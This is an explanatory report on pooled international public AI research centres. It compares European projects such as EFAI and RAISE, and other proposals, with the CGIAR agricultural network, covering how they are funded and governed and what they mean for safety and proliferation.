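# Internationally pooled public AI research centres and their consequences for safety and proliferation

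## Pooled public research centres and why they are proposed for AI

A pooled public AI research centre is paid for jointly by several countries or donors, has a mandate to serve the public interest, and does AI research itself instead of only regulating the field or funding other people's work. Academics and think tanks have proposed such centres for years. On 2 December 2026, seven European countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, which will pool public computing power and private money in an open, non-profit laboratory, according to the French presidency's press release (Élysée, *Europe Launches EFAI*, 2026). Supporters mostly talk about technological independence, economic growth and help for poorer countries. Whether the world would be safer if countries jointly paid for public AI research and shared the results is a separate question.

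A centre that gives its work away could protect people everywhere by publishing a better way to test whether an AI system will help someone build a weapon, but it could also endanger them by releasing a system that can help build one.

### International public goods

The economic case for pooling starts from the idea of an international public good. Its benefits cross borders, and it is both non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (it is hard to keep people from using it). *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), traces the idea to Paul Samuelson's 1954 theory of public expenditure and adds that both properties come in degrees. A loaf of bread has neither. A subscription television channel is non-rival, since one more viewer takes nothing from the rest, but the broadcaster can lock out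 anyone who hasn't paid. Fish on the high seas are non-excludable but rival, since anyone can go after them and each catch leaves fewer. Knowledge of how a disease spreads has both properties, and it is useful in every country.

Markets undersupply goods like this because a company can't charge the people who benefit. A government can fund them from taxes, but it will weigh the full cost against its own citizens' share of the benefit. It can also free-ride on research that another government pays for. Research can therefore go unfunded even when its worldwide benefits exceed its cost, because no single country gains enough to justify paying for it alone. Pooling divides the cost among the countries that benefit, though each may still be tempted to let the others pay.

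Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, apply this reasoning to AI safety research, which they think may be underfunded by default. The reasoning does not apply to AI research in general. Companies spend enormous sums on building capable models because they can keep the models on their own servers and charge for access. A proposal for another developer of powerful AI therefore needs a different justification.

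AI models also don't fit the textbook categories neatly. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so the file is non-rival, but running it takes chips and electricity, which are rival. Whether anyone can exclude users depends on what the developer does with the file. Stinckwich and colleagues found that openness alone does little for countries that lack the computing power, data and expertise to use what they download.

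### CGIAR

CGIAR is the best-known international research network to have given away useful products on a very large scale. Donors founded it in 1971 as the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research. It grew out of the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat, rice and later other crops in developing countries from the 1960s, together with fertiliser and irrigation. The founders hoped to repeat the bumper harvests of Mexico, India and the Philippines with other crops and in other places. CGIAR's donors, which include national governments, development agencies, private foundations and international bodies such as the World Bank, fund research centres that have kept a good deal of autonomy. There were four centres at the start and there are 13 today. Most are in developing countries, and each has its own speciality, such as rice in the Philippines, maize and wheat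 in Mexico, and potatoes in Peru. In *When Public Goods Go Private*, a history of CGIAR's intellectual property policy, Jefferson writes that in 1971 the centres regarded privatising their results as contrary to the network's mission. Their scientists worked with national research systems to pass new crop varieties to farmers free of charge. CGIAR still describes its research as producing international public goods.

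### What an AI centre could give away

CGIAR gave away seed, and the nearest equivalent in AI is a set of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it, including by training away its safeguards. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through an interface, where it can watch for misuse and cut users off.

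A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached by any model at the time. Models lose this status quickly. Ho and colleagues remarked in 2023 that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

Proliferation means the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors. Publishing a model's weights is the most obvious way for this to happen, but capabilities can also spread through methods, trained people or theft, so a centre that never published a model could still leak one. Ho and colleagues point out that researchers with access to a company's advanced model might copy its weights, clone it by training another model on its outputs, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it.

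Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what would have happened without it. Suppose a centre publishes a model that is good at writing malicious software. An attacker gains very little if an equally good model has been available to download for a year, but a lot if every comparable model sits behind a monitored interface. Marginal risk also changes over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run costing $100 million would cost $1 million four years later. One of the estimates comes from image-recognition models, so the figure is rough for other kinds of model, but if the direction is right, holding a model back mainly delays access to its capabilities.

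### Three different jobs

People use similar names for quite different institutions, most of all "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes several versions of it: an international project to develop frontier AI, a facility that only supplies computing power to large research projects, and a centre for applications such as clean energy and medicine. Ho and colleagues combine two jobs in one proposed body, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or acquire cutting-edge systems and also bring them to poorer societies. When judging safety, it makes more sense to separate three jobs: building frontier models, researching safety, and adapting existing models to the needs of poorer countries.

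The most ambitious safety case is for a centre that builds frontier models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that moving a large share of frontier development into one international institution could make it easier to keep that development safe and secure, and that public funding would give the institution different incentives from a company's. The first argument holds only if the centre takes over much of the existing companies' frontier work instead of adding to it. Ho and colleagues add that such a centre could give experts a head start in studying new threats, and could use its models to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure. The central difficulty, they note, is that a model strong enough to defend against dangerous AI is probably a highly capable general-purpose model, and dangerous in the wrong hands. The centre might therefore have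 to restrict the movement of its weights and turn some countries away, in which case it would share much less than CGIAR did.

A safety research centre would mostly produce methods. Ho and colleagues describe an "AI Safety Project" with its own computing power and engineers, and with access to advanced models under agreements with the companies that make them. Its staff would measure dangerous capabilities, train models to behave reliably and study how to deploy them securely. It could publish what matters for safety while licensing commercially valuable discoveries to its members. Proliferation is a smaller but real worry here. Researchers can design tests and stage mock attacks through an interface, but interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, requires the weights. Ho and colleagues suggest using older and less sensitive models for some of that work. They also worry that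 companies may refuse access and that the centre may draw scarce safety experts away from the laboratories building the most powerful systems.

An adaptation centre would take existing models and make them useful where companies have little reason to try, for example in neglected languages or for small farms. CGIAR has started doing some of this through *AgriLLM*, an AI advisory service for farmers in the Global South. In June 2025, the project held two workshops to collect questions and answers reflecting the concerns of smallholders, the advisers who visit them, researchers and policymakers. An adaptation centre's marginal risk should usually be low because it starts with models that other people already have, unless the adaptation teaches a model something dangerous. Its direct contribution to safety is probably low too. Ho and colleagues doubt that it would even be efficient development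 aid, since a lack of education, infrastructure and local business holds poorer societies back more than a lack of access to AI does. A survey by Stinckwich and colleagues is consistent with this view, as respondents from countries less prepared for AI put more weight on free access, local languages and training. It had only 37 participants, so the regional differences are suggestive at best.

In a table matching institutional functions to goals, Ho and colleagues marked safety research, frontier development and wider access as "maybe" serving the goal of safe development and use. They gave a "yes" to building consensus about risks and setting safety standards, which are jobs for advisory panels and standard-setters. The table therefore does not clearly endorse pooled research on safety grounds. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which a public frontier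 developer would compete with. That might help to explain the "maybe" for frontier development, but it less easily explains the "maybe" for safety research.

### CERN and Airbus as rival precedents

Most proposals take their model from physics or aviation. CERN lets physicists from many countries share machines that no single country would want to pay for alone. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* presents the case made by Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, for a treaty-based, publicly governed centre with CERN's independence and stability. *Building CERN for AI*, from the think tank CFG, puts more stress on trust, arguing that organisations will hold back from AI until Europe has trustworthy systems of its own. This concern is about reliability and adoption, rather than the danger that a model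 will help somebody attack a power grid.

The United States, China and Russia all help pay for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, which shows that rivals can share a big science project. But CERN's main output is knowledge about particles, which few people outside physics can use, for good or ill. CERN's example therefore offers little guidance on releasing a powerful product, and is more useful for working out how to share an expensive machine.

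In the 1970s, European governments pooled money and talent to create Airbus, an aircraft manufacturer that could compete with Boeing. *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) proposes that middle powers do the same for AI by creating an international public-private frontier laboratory. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* likewise proposes a "Public AI Company" with a credible business model. A company that depends on sales has good reason to guard its model weights, which would limit proliferation, but it also has good reason to race its competitors. If it can refuse people who don't pay, its products are not public goods in the economist's sense.

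CGIAR differs from both on the point that matters most for proliferation, because its centres gave away products that people could use directly. A farmer could sow the seed, a breeder in another country could cross it with a local variety, and the centre had no practical way to recall it. Many beneficiaries lived in countries that had paid little or nothing. Developers release open-weight models in much the same way. CGIAR therefore offers decades of evidence, unavailable from a particle accelerator or an aircraft factory, about what happens after an international public body releases a useful product.

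### An early comparison with the Green Revolution

The economist Daron Acemoglu connected AI with the Green Revolution in a 2020 column for Project Syndicate. Worried about jobs, he argued that a handful of American and Chinese companies were steering AI towards automation, which suits rich countries where labour is expensive but does little for countries whose main advantage is plentiful, cheap labour. Economists of the 1970s and 1980s called this "inappropriate technology". Acemoglu compared this to farming, where seeds and chemicals developed for temperate countries often do poorly in the tropics, so research in rich countries leaves poor farmers further behind.

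As a remedy, Acemoglu proposed that rich countries redirect AI towards tools that make workers more productive, and that developing countries set out their own vision for the technology, with coordination and funding from organisations such as the United Nations. He called this a Green Revolution for AI, and he credited developing countries with most of the intellectual leadership of the original. The column still makes a good case for adaptation research, but it is much less useful on safety, because it is about automation and inequality and does not cover the case where a freely shared model is dangerous.

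He mentioned the International Rice Research Institute, which became one of CGIAR's first four centres, but did not propose an equivalent for AI. Nobody else seems to have published a detailed proposal modelled on CGIAR. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022), an early plan for a multilateral institute, examined cooperative research centres, US federally funded research centres and binational research organisations. Ho and colleagues looked to CERN, ITER, vaccine partnerships and nuclear agencies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) cited CERN and Airbus. CGIAR runs an AI Hub in Abu Dhabi, but the hub applies AI to agriculture and has no plan for organising AI research in general.

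The comparison between CGIAR and a pooled AI centre is therefore an inference from two separate literatures, one by historians and economists of agriculture and the other by AI policy researchers. These groups have hardly discussed each other's subject, and no proponent has yet had to defend the analogy in detail.

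## What the proposed and existing AI projects would pool

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which hasn't opened yet, is the closest any group of countries has come to founding a pooled public AI research centre. Most of the other candidates are only proposals. The table compares eight projects by who pays, who belongs, what members contribute, what the project produces and who gets it. The entries for unbuilt projects are simplified because their designers left many details open.

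| Project | Who pays | Who belongs | What they pool | What it produces | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI (launched 2026, not yet open) | Companies, with computing time from governments | Seven EU countries and the European Commission | Money, computing power, data, people | Research and new kinds of AI system | Scientists, through open science, and European start-ups |
| RAISE (EU pilot since 2025) | The EU budget, with contributions in kind from companies and foundations | EU bodies, member states, research groups, companies | Computing power, data, people, research funding | AI research and AI tools for science | Scientists, then European industry |
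| Public AI Company, or "Airbus for AI" (2025 proposal) | Governments and private investors | Middle powers | Money, computing power, people | Frontier models and services | Customers, on terms still to be set |
| Oxford blueprint (2025 proposal) | Participating governments | Countries that cannot match the US or China alone | Money, computing power, people | Advanced AI models | Mainly the participating countries |
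| CFG's "CERN for AI" (proposal) | European and partner governments, with companies | European countries and close partners | Money, computing power, data, people | Trustworthy general-purpose models | European public bodies, researchers and firms |
| Frontier AI Collaborative (2023 proposal) | Governments and companies | Countries at all income levels, with possible exclusions | Money and access to advanced models | Cutting-edge systems, built or bought | Members, including poorer countries |
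| MAGIC (2023 proposal) | Member states | Signatories of an international agreement | All development of advanced AI | Advanced AI under tight security | Signatories |
| AgriLLM (existing CGIAR project) | CGIAR and its partners | Agricultural researchers and advisers | Farming questions and expert answers | An AI advisory service | Farmers and the people who advise them |

### The European Future AI Initiative

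Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland founded EFAI together with the European Commission. According to the Élysée, it will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the Lidl supermarkets, and the American chipmaker AMD. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year on public computers for five years. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one specialised chip for training and running AI models.

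So far, the companies have made a firmer promise than the governments, which is an odd start for a public research centre. Each country still has to settle exactly what it will contribute, according to Paperjam's *IA*, a news report from Luxembourg. Unlike CGIAR's mostly public and charitable donors, AMD sells the kind of chip that an AI laboratory needs. Such a donor doesn't necessarily distort the research, but the more a centre depends on donors with something to sell, the weaker its claim that its incentives differ from a company's.

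The founders plan to use a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that lets several EU countries run a digital project together, and the Commission has promised to speed up approval. EFAI already has an advisory committee that includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

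EFAI's founders want to fill a gap between venture capital and universities. Investors won't wait long enough for some kinds of research to pay off, and academic laboratories can't assemble the chips and engineers the work requires. The founders also want to go beyond large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but have said little publicly about what should come next.

An earlier plan offers some clues. EFAI appears to have grown out of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission meant to launch in the first quarter of 2026. The initials match, as do the non-profit form and the leading governments. According to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, the early priorities included four areas:

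- reinforcement learning, which trains a system through trial, error and reward
- agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks by themselves
- physical AI, such as the software that controls robots
- world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action.

If EFAI keeps these priorities, agentic AI is the main proliferation concern among them, because a system that can spend hours finding and repairing software flaws without help can probably exploit those flaws too.

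It is also unclear who will receive the results. The founders promise open science, but they also want EFAI to produce a new generation of European start-ups. According to CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, the earlier plan was to hand the most promising ventures to private investors once they were ready to take over. These aims can conflict, because a start-up whose business depends on a new training method will want to keep that method from its competitors. "Open" could also mean that EFAI publishes papers, code or model weights, and only publishing the weights would give others a finished system.

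### How far 100 million GPU-hours would go

A year has 8,760 hours, so the planned public contribution equals the output of about 11,400 chips running day and night:

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400

Allowing for interruptions, governments would have to set aside about 14,300 chips if the chips did useful work 80% of the time.

This is a lot of computing power for academic research, but not for training a frontier model. According to E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*, the EU wants to support four "gigafactories" (large AI data centres) with 25,000 to 75,000 specialised chips each, and three with 40,000 to 100,000. EFAI's public allocation would equal less than half of the smallest centre and about a ninth of the largest. Training one model for 90 days on a 100,000-chip centre would use 216 million GPU-hours, more than EFAI would get from its member countries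 in two years.

The gigafactories are an attempt to catch up, so they are probably smaller than what the leading companies already have. They may also arrive late. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the plan as stalling in November.

Counting chips gives only a rough comparison, since an hour on a new chip can do the work of several hours on an old one. Location also matters, because training a single large model requires thousands of chips in constant communication. Time scattered across several countries' supercomputers is therefore better suited to many medium-sized experiments than to one very large run. The public allocation is a minimum, though. EFAI could spend some of its private money on more computing power, or AMD could provide chips.

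The governments' contribution looks more substantial in money terms. At an assumed price of €2 per GPU-hour, 100 million hours would be worth €200 million a year, compared with an average of €160 million a year from the companies. But CFG, citing the research group Epoch AI, warned that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets would be able to train frontier models. CFG also estimated that development costs grow 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, if a frontier model cost €1 billion in 2027, one in 2029 would cost about €12 billion. EFAI's public allocation would still be 100 million hours a year, although newer chips would do more computation per hour.

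Bringing in more of Europe wouldn't close the gap. The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) puts the EU's share of the world's AI computing capacity at less than 5%, against 75% for the United States and 15% for China. A laboratory using every AI chip in the EU would therefore have less than a fifteenth of American capacity. Canada has obtained access for its researchers and start-ups to Jupiter, a supercomputer in Germany, and to other EU-funded machines, but *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (Loupia, 2026) concludes that Canadian and European computing capacity together still falls well short of the giant American data centres.

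EFAI therefore can't bring a large share of the world's frontier development under international control, which is the most ambitious safety benefit people hope for from a pooled centre. It would be one more laboratory, and a fairly small one. Its size also makes it less dangerous, because models that trail those already available add little risk. Its methods could matter more than its models, because if EFAI published a much cheaper way to train capable systems, the organisations with the most chips could make the most of it.

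### RAISE

The Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) is older than EFAI and has a broader membership, but the European Commission designed it as a "virtual institute". It is meant to bring together computing power, data, talent and research funding from the EU, its member states and the private sector, both to advance AI itself and to help scientists in other fields use it.

Most of the work would take place in networks of existing research groups. One set of networks would cover particular scientific subjects, and another would connect Europe's frontier AI laboratories. In the Commission's example, a materials science network would share data and results, then use AI models and automated laboratories to design better batteries or materials that capture carbon. All scientists could build on the discoveries, and the Commission wants European companies to turn them into products quickly.

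The Commission budgeted a modest €108 million for the pilot, from its Horizon Europe research programme. *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*, from CEPIS, a federation of European computing societies, also lists €600 million to give researchers access to the AI gigafactories. None of the gigafactories has been built, so this money can't buy time on them yet.

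When the Commission launched the RAISE pilot in November 2025, Science|Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025) reported worries about its scale, speed and flexibility. The worry about speed seems to have been reasonable, since RAISE was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, when the Commission was looking for members for its academic advisory board (era.gv.at, *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026).

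In October 2026, the Commission opened a scheme for companies and foundations to contribute money, advanced models, computing capacity, data or training to RAISE. Early participants included Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the French AI company Mistral, the drug company Sanofi and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Contributors have to show sustained support for science beyond their direct commercial interests, and the Commission will review the scheme every year.

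Access to a company's models can help a scientist analyse proteins, but it doesn't give a public institution control over those models. The company can normally decide what the scientist may do with them and when access ends. This arrangement is less generous than CGIAR's seed sharing, but it also carries less risk of proliferation.

RAISE only partly fits the definition of a pooled public AI research centre. It has a public mandate and several sources of funding, but it mainly funds and coordinates research at other institutions. EFAI would fit better, because its founders want a dedicated laboratory with its own research programme. CFG saw the two as complementary parts of a larger system. Gigafactories would supply chips, the EU's Data Union Strategy would open up data for training, and RAISE would connect existing researchers. The frontier laboratory would do the work best kept in-house,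 including research that is security-sensitive or has both civilian and military uses.

### The many meanings of "CERN for AI"

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued proposals for a "CERN for AI". The label is used so loosely that two supporters of the idea may agree on almost nothing except that governments should cooperate.

RAISE is one of the more loosely organised projects. *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025), published on EURAXESS, an EU website for researchers, presented it as a future "CERN for AI", although RAISE is a virtual network and CERN is known for a giant machine in one place. As part of RAISE, CERN itself is now working with Mistral on what they describe as the largest foundation model in physics, meaning a model trained on broad data that scientists can adapt to different tasks. Despite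 CERN's involvement, the project has little to do with the international laboratories that most people mean by "CERN for AI".

CFG uses the label for something much closer to a conventional institution, a European laboratory that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. In its advice on the Frontier AI Initiative, CFG drew on the example of CERN, which has researchers of more than 100 nationalities. It argued that teams that mix nationalities and employers make it easier to move resources to the most promising project instead of giving each country its share. CFG also wanted Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to take part, for their researchers, money and infrastructure. EFAI's seven founding countries are all in the EU, so it has started with a narrower group than CFG wanted.

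The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, is at the strict end of the proposals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on all other advanced development, but not on narrower systems, and would share the benefits among themselves. The proposal applies the safety argument for pooling in full, since an institution with a monopoly has no competitors to keep up with. Without the moratorium, MAGIC would be one developer among others, and Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis didn't try to show that countries would accept it.

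The Frontier AI Collaborative, which Ho and colleagues described in the same year, was much more open. It would be a partnership between governments and companies, and would aim to serve poorer countries. This makes it more like CGIAR than any other large proposal is, because most of the others would give priority to the countries that pay.

### An Airbus, or one country acting alone

An "Airbus for AI" is meant to help middle powers such as Canada or France, which have skilled researchers and some money but probably not enough of either to keep up with the United States or China. Public AI's brief proposes a Public AI Company that would sell useful products to pay for part of its work. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the University of Oxford, likewise examines what a group of countries could build together that none could build alone. Both proposals differ from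 RAISE in scale and purpose because they aim to create a serious developer of advanced AI.

A company has some advantages over a research network. It can own its models, make decisions without consulting dozens of partner institutions, and learn from sales whether anyone wants what it makes. But it couldn't give everything away, so governments would need to decide in advance how much of the work they were buying for the public and how much the company could keep for paying customers.

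Governments can pursue the same goal without pooling their money. In May 2026, Germany launched Next Frontier AI, a €125 million programme to help create advanced AI laboratories across Europe (TechCentral.ie, *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort*, 2026). SPRIND, the German agency for breakthrough innovation, manages the programme. Jano Costard, SPRIND's head of challenges, said that global competition was moving too fast to wait for others to enter the market.

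The German programme has a larger budget than the RAISE pilot, and one agency can spend it without first negotiating other countries' contributions. But Germany pays the whole bill for laboratories that may benefit its neighbours, which is the free-rider problem that pooling is supposed to solve. Paying alone may still be worth it if the main goal is speed. Germany can easily afford €125 million, and the case for pooling is stronger for work that no single country can afford.

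### AgriLLM and the CGIAR AI Hub

CGIAR provides a small, working example of pooling for AI. Its agricultural advisory service, AgriLLM, needs reliable knowledge about particular crops, pests and soils in a form that an AI system can use. This knowledge is scarce, and the project's workshops were a way to collect it. The service doesn't depend on a vast collection of chips, as a frontier laboratory does. A company in California could supply a better general model, but it would have trouble finding out what cassava farmers need to ask.

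CGIAR's centres are well placed to collect this knowledge because they already work with researchers and farm advisers in many developing countries. The AI Hub in Abu Dhabi gives the network a base for applying AI to the rest of its agricultural research. The finished advice is free to use, as CGIAR's seed has traditionally been.

A mistake by AgriLLM could cause a farmer to lose a harvest, so careful testing is a matter of ordinary safety. But a service that explains when to plant maize is of very little use to an attacker. AgriLLM shows that an agricultural network can make AI for the public good without training a powerful model, but it provides almost no evidence about how such a network would handle a powerful model.

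### Safety or independence

MAGIC, which is still a proposal, is the only one of the eight projects devoted solely to safety. Ho and colleagues gave their Collaborative a safety role alongside its role in spreading access. CFG recommended that the Frontier AI Initiative concentrate on interpretable, controllable and robust systems, and all three properties would also be useful in safety research. But CFG defended this focus partly on commercial grounds, expecting trustworthy systems to be more widely adopted and so bring higher returns. It also worried that reliance on American or Chinese providers would expose Europe to data theft, service restrictions and poor terms of trade.

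In its plans for RAISE, the Commission promised basic research into the limitations of AI and support for systems that are explainable, reliable and safe. Throughout the same strategy, it also worries about Europe falling behind in computing power, patents and talent. Safety is one of RAISE's aims, alongside scientific progress and technological sovereignty (the ability to rely on Europe's own technology), but the Commission's headline measures are mostly about access to resources.

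EFAI leans further towards independence. Its founders opened their announcement with the aims of industrial competitiveness, scientific leadership, democratic resilience and technological sovereignty, but not AI safety. Telecompaper described the laboratory as part of an effort to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, and Germany gave much the same reason for Next Frontier AI. At the close of the Paris conference where EFAI began, President Emmanuel Macron said of Europe's efforts in AI that "we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. The article also reported a separate pledge by eight large European companies to work together on AI.

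EFAI and RAISE both aim to make Europe less dependent on the United States, but they rely on American-owned companies. AMD is among EFAI's first backers, and RAISE has accepted help from Nvidia and Google DeepMind. This may be a sensible compromise for institutions that need chips now, but it gives those companies some influence over what the projects can do.

A laboratory founded for independence can still do good safety research. For example, EFAI's researchers could study how to control agentic systems while they learn to build them. But unless the founders reserve money and computing time for safety, that research will have to compete with the breakthroughs and start-ups they have promised for the equivalent of 11,400 chips.

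## How CGIAR is funded and who decides

CGIAR began in 1971 as an informal group of donors. The Rockefeller and Ford Foundations had already set up several research centres, but they couldn't afford one for every important crop and climate. The World Bank, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the UN Development Programme sponsored CGIAR so that governments, aid agencies and foundations could share the cost.

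Each donor chose which centres and programmes its money supported. Each centre was a separate legal body with its own board, director general and agreement with its host country. A Technical Advisory Committee of outside experts recommended priorities, but it couldn't make a donor pay for anything or order a centre to stop.

This made expansion easy, since a donor interested in livestock or dry farmland could back a new centre without persuading everyone else to pay. The network grew to 13 centres by 1983 and 18 a decade later, before mergers reduced the number. The funding arrangement was much less effective at getting the centres to work together. They competed for the same donors and duplicated some of one another's research, and each donor had to deal with many separate organisations.

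### Three rounds of reform

In 2008, CGIAR's members began an overhaul to reduce this duplication and give donors a single point of contact. Donors and centres agreed on new principles in 2009, and in 2010 15 centres formed a consortium with a central board. Donors could pay into a common fund, which financed joint research programmes through contracts with the centres. The common strategy came late, so the centres had to adjust programmes they had already designed. The consortium became an international organisation in 2012, but the centres remained legally separate.

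The next reform, in 2016, gave donors and centres a shared framework. A System Council of donors and developing countries would set strategy, and a System Organization would coordinate the centres. The reform also changed who sat on the central board (CGIAR, 2016). Nine outsiders and the consortium's chief executive had held the votes, but centre representatives would now hold seven of the nine votes. This gave the centres more influence over decisions they would have to carry out, and it put them in charge of the body meant to coordinate them.

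In November 2019 the Council approved "One CGIAR", the boldest attempt to bring the network together. Its designers thought that problems of food, land, water and climate had become too closely connected for separate centres to handle. They wanted a common mission, shared services, a new way of organising research, and more money, with a larger share of it pooled. They also wanted one board to govern all the centres.

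As a first step, CGIAR (2020) planned for the same eight to ten people to run the central board and hold two-thirds of the votes on every centre's board. The centres objected that a single board would conflict with their agreements with host countries, so the designers settled for the two-thirds majority. Twelve centres signed an integration agreement in February 2023. The dryland crops centre in India joined them that October, but two forestry centres stayed out.

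### Seven people on twelve boards

The new arrangement was already in trouble by the time the centres signed. CGIAR hired Morrow Sodali, a governance consultancy, to examine it. The resulting *CGIAR Unified Governance Review* (2023) drew on 64 interviews and a survey of 145 insiders. A third of respondents thought the arrangement was fit for purpose, while 57% thought it wasn't.

The most obvious problem was the workload. Seven central board members each sat on twelve centre boards, which meant 24 meetings a year on top of their central board work. One of them was contracted for 30 days a year but worked 120, mostly on the centres' affairs. Some centre boards couldn't make decisions because too few members turned up. Their meetings shrank from two or three days to two or three hours, twice a year, and CGIAR asked them to disband the committees that had overseen areas such as finance and research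 programmes.

Formally, this was the most central control CGIAR had ever had, but Morrow Sodali found that the common members were reluctant to use their majority and that centre boards still settled most questions by consensus. The common members also had a legal duty to put each centre's interests first while sitting on its board, although they had been sent there to represent the whole network.

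It was also unclear whether the Council or the central board had final authority. One executive told the reviewers that a decision could involve more than 70 people. Many people at the centres felt that donors from the Global North had imposed the reform on them. Host governments felt ignored too, although they give the centres legal status, tax exemptions and, in some cases, land and buildings.

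The findings about access to information matter more for safety. A shared audit and risk committee was probably the most popular part of the reform, but its own members rated oversight across the network at −0.63 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.17 among everyone surveyed. One member warned that future members would know the centres less well, and that if a centre wanted to hide something, "they could very easily hide it". An executive complained that centre directors wouldn't let the central human resources team see their personnel data.

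Most of this evidence is the opinion of insiders, many of whom stood to gain or lose power. The survey measured how satisfied they were and doesn't show whether the research got worse. But the complaints about workload are easy to believe, and some came from central board members describing their own jobs.

### Pooled and earmarked money

Donors can fund the centres through the CGIAR Trust Fund, which the World Bank manages, or by signing a contract directly with a centre, which is known as bilateral funding. The Trust Fund has separate "windows" for different kinds of contribution. Through Window 1, donors pay into a common pool and the Council decides how to divide it, although a donor can still name a programme it wants to support. CGIAR dropped Window 2, for money aimed at particular programmes, in 2022, but it appears again in the 2026 budget. Through Window 3, a donor picks projects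 that fit the common strategy.

Unrestricted funding is a narrower category than pooled funding. In the *CGIAR System Framework* (2026), it means money in the Trust Fund that the donor hasn't assigned to a specific centre or research programme, while earmarked money has been assigned. Some pooled money is earmarked, so the pooled share overstates how much the central bodies can freely move around.

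One CGIAR's designers wanted at least half of all funding to be pooled by 2022, and at least 70% by the end of 2024. Pooled funding increased, but Morrow Sodali found that it fell well short of these targets and that bilateral funding was still the largest source. Many interviewees asked why a centre should follow One CGIAR's priorities when only 30% of its money came from pooled funding.

The figures since then look similar. *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (Fowler and Coffey, 2026) puts the network's combined budget at about $1 billion in 2024, with only about a third going to CGIAR as a whole or to its established initiatives. For 2026, CGIAR (2025) expected $221.1 million in pooled funds, including $201.7 million in new contributions. The pooled funds equal about 22% of the 2024 budget, but their share of the 2026 budget will be higher if the total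 budget has fallen since 2024.

Earmarked funding limits a central board's control. Suppose donors have tied 80 of every 100 dollars to projects of their choice. If the board wants the whole network to do more safety testing, it can redirect at most 20 dollars, and probably less, because some of that money already pays for salaries and laboratories.

Suppose the board objects to a project at a centre with a budget of $100 million, split in the same way. The board can withhold $20 million. If a donor is paying for the project with an earmarked grant, the centre loses money for its other work, and the project can continue. Another donor could replace the $20 million, and the board has no right to stop the centre from accepting it. If CGIAR had reached its 70% target, the board could have withheld $70 million, which would be much harder to replace.

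Centres also differ widely from this average. Larger centres are better at winning bilateral grants, so they depend less on the pool than smaller ones do. If a large centre got 10% of its income from the pool and a small one got 50%, losing pooled money would take five times as large a share of the small centre's budget. In an AI network, the centres with the most outside money would probably also be the most able to train a powerful model, so the central board would have the least financial influence over the centres it most needed to influence.

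### Aid cuts and another reorganisation

CGIAR has been trying to increase pooled funding while several of its main donors are cutting foreign aid. The SAIFood blog post *The Future of CGIAR and Public-Private Partnerships* cited projections that American aid would fall from $64 billion in 2023 to $28 billion in 2026, and put American contributions to the CGIAR Trust Fund at $656 million as of 2022. According to the Pulitzer Center's *For the World's Food Supply, Federal Funding Cuts Have Long-Term Impacts* (2026), the US Agency for International Development had been a major supporter of agricultural research around the world, and researchers were now abandoning many studies or scaling them back.

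American support for farm research abroad has clearly fallen, but it is unclear how much CGIAR itself has lost. The United States is still involved. It came first in CGIAR's *Funder Voting Seat Reconciliation* (2025), a list of donors entitled to vote on the Council, and its delegates attended the Council's June 2026 meeting. But a seat doesn't prove that a donor is paying as much as before, because donors can qualify on a weighted average instead of a new pledge.

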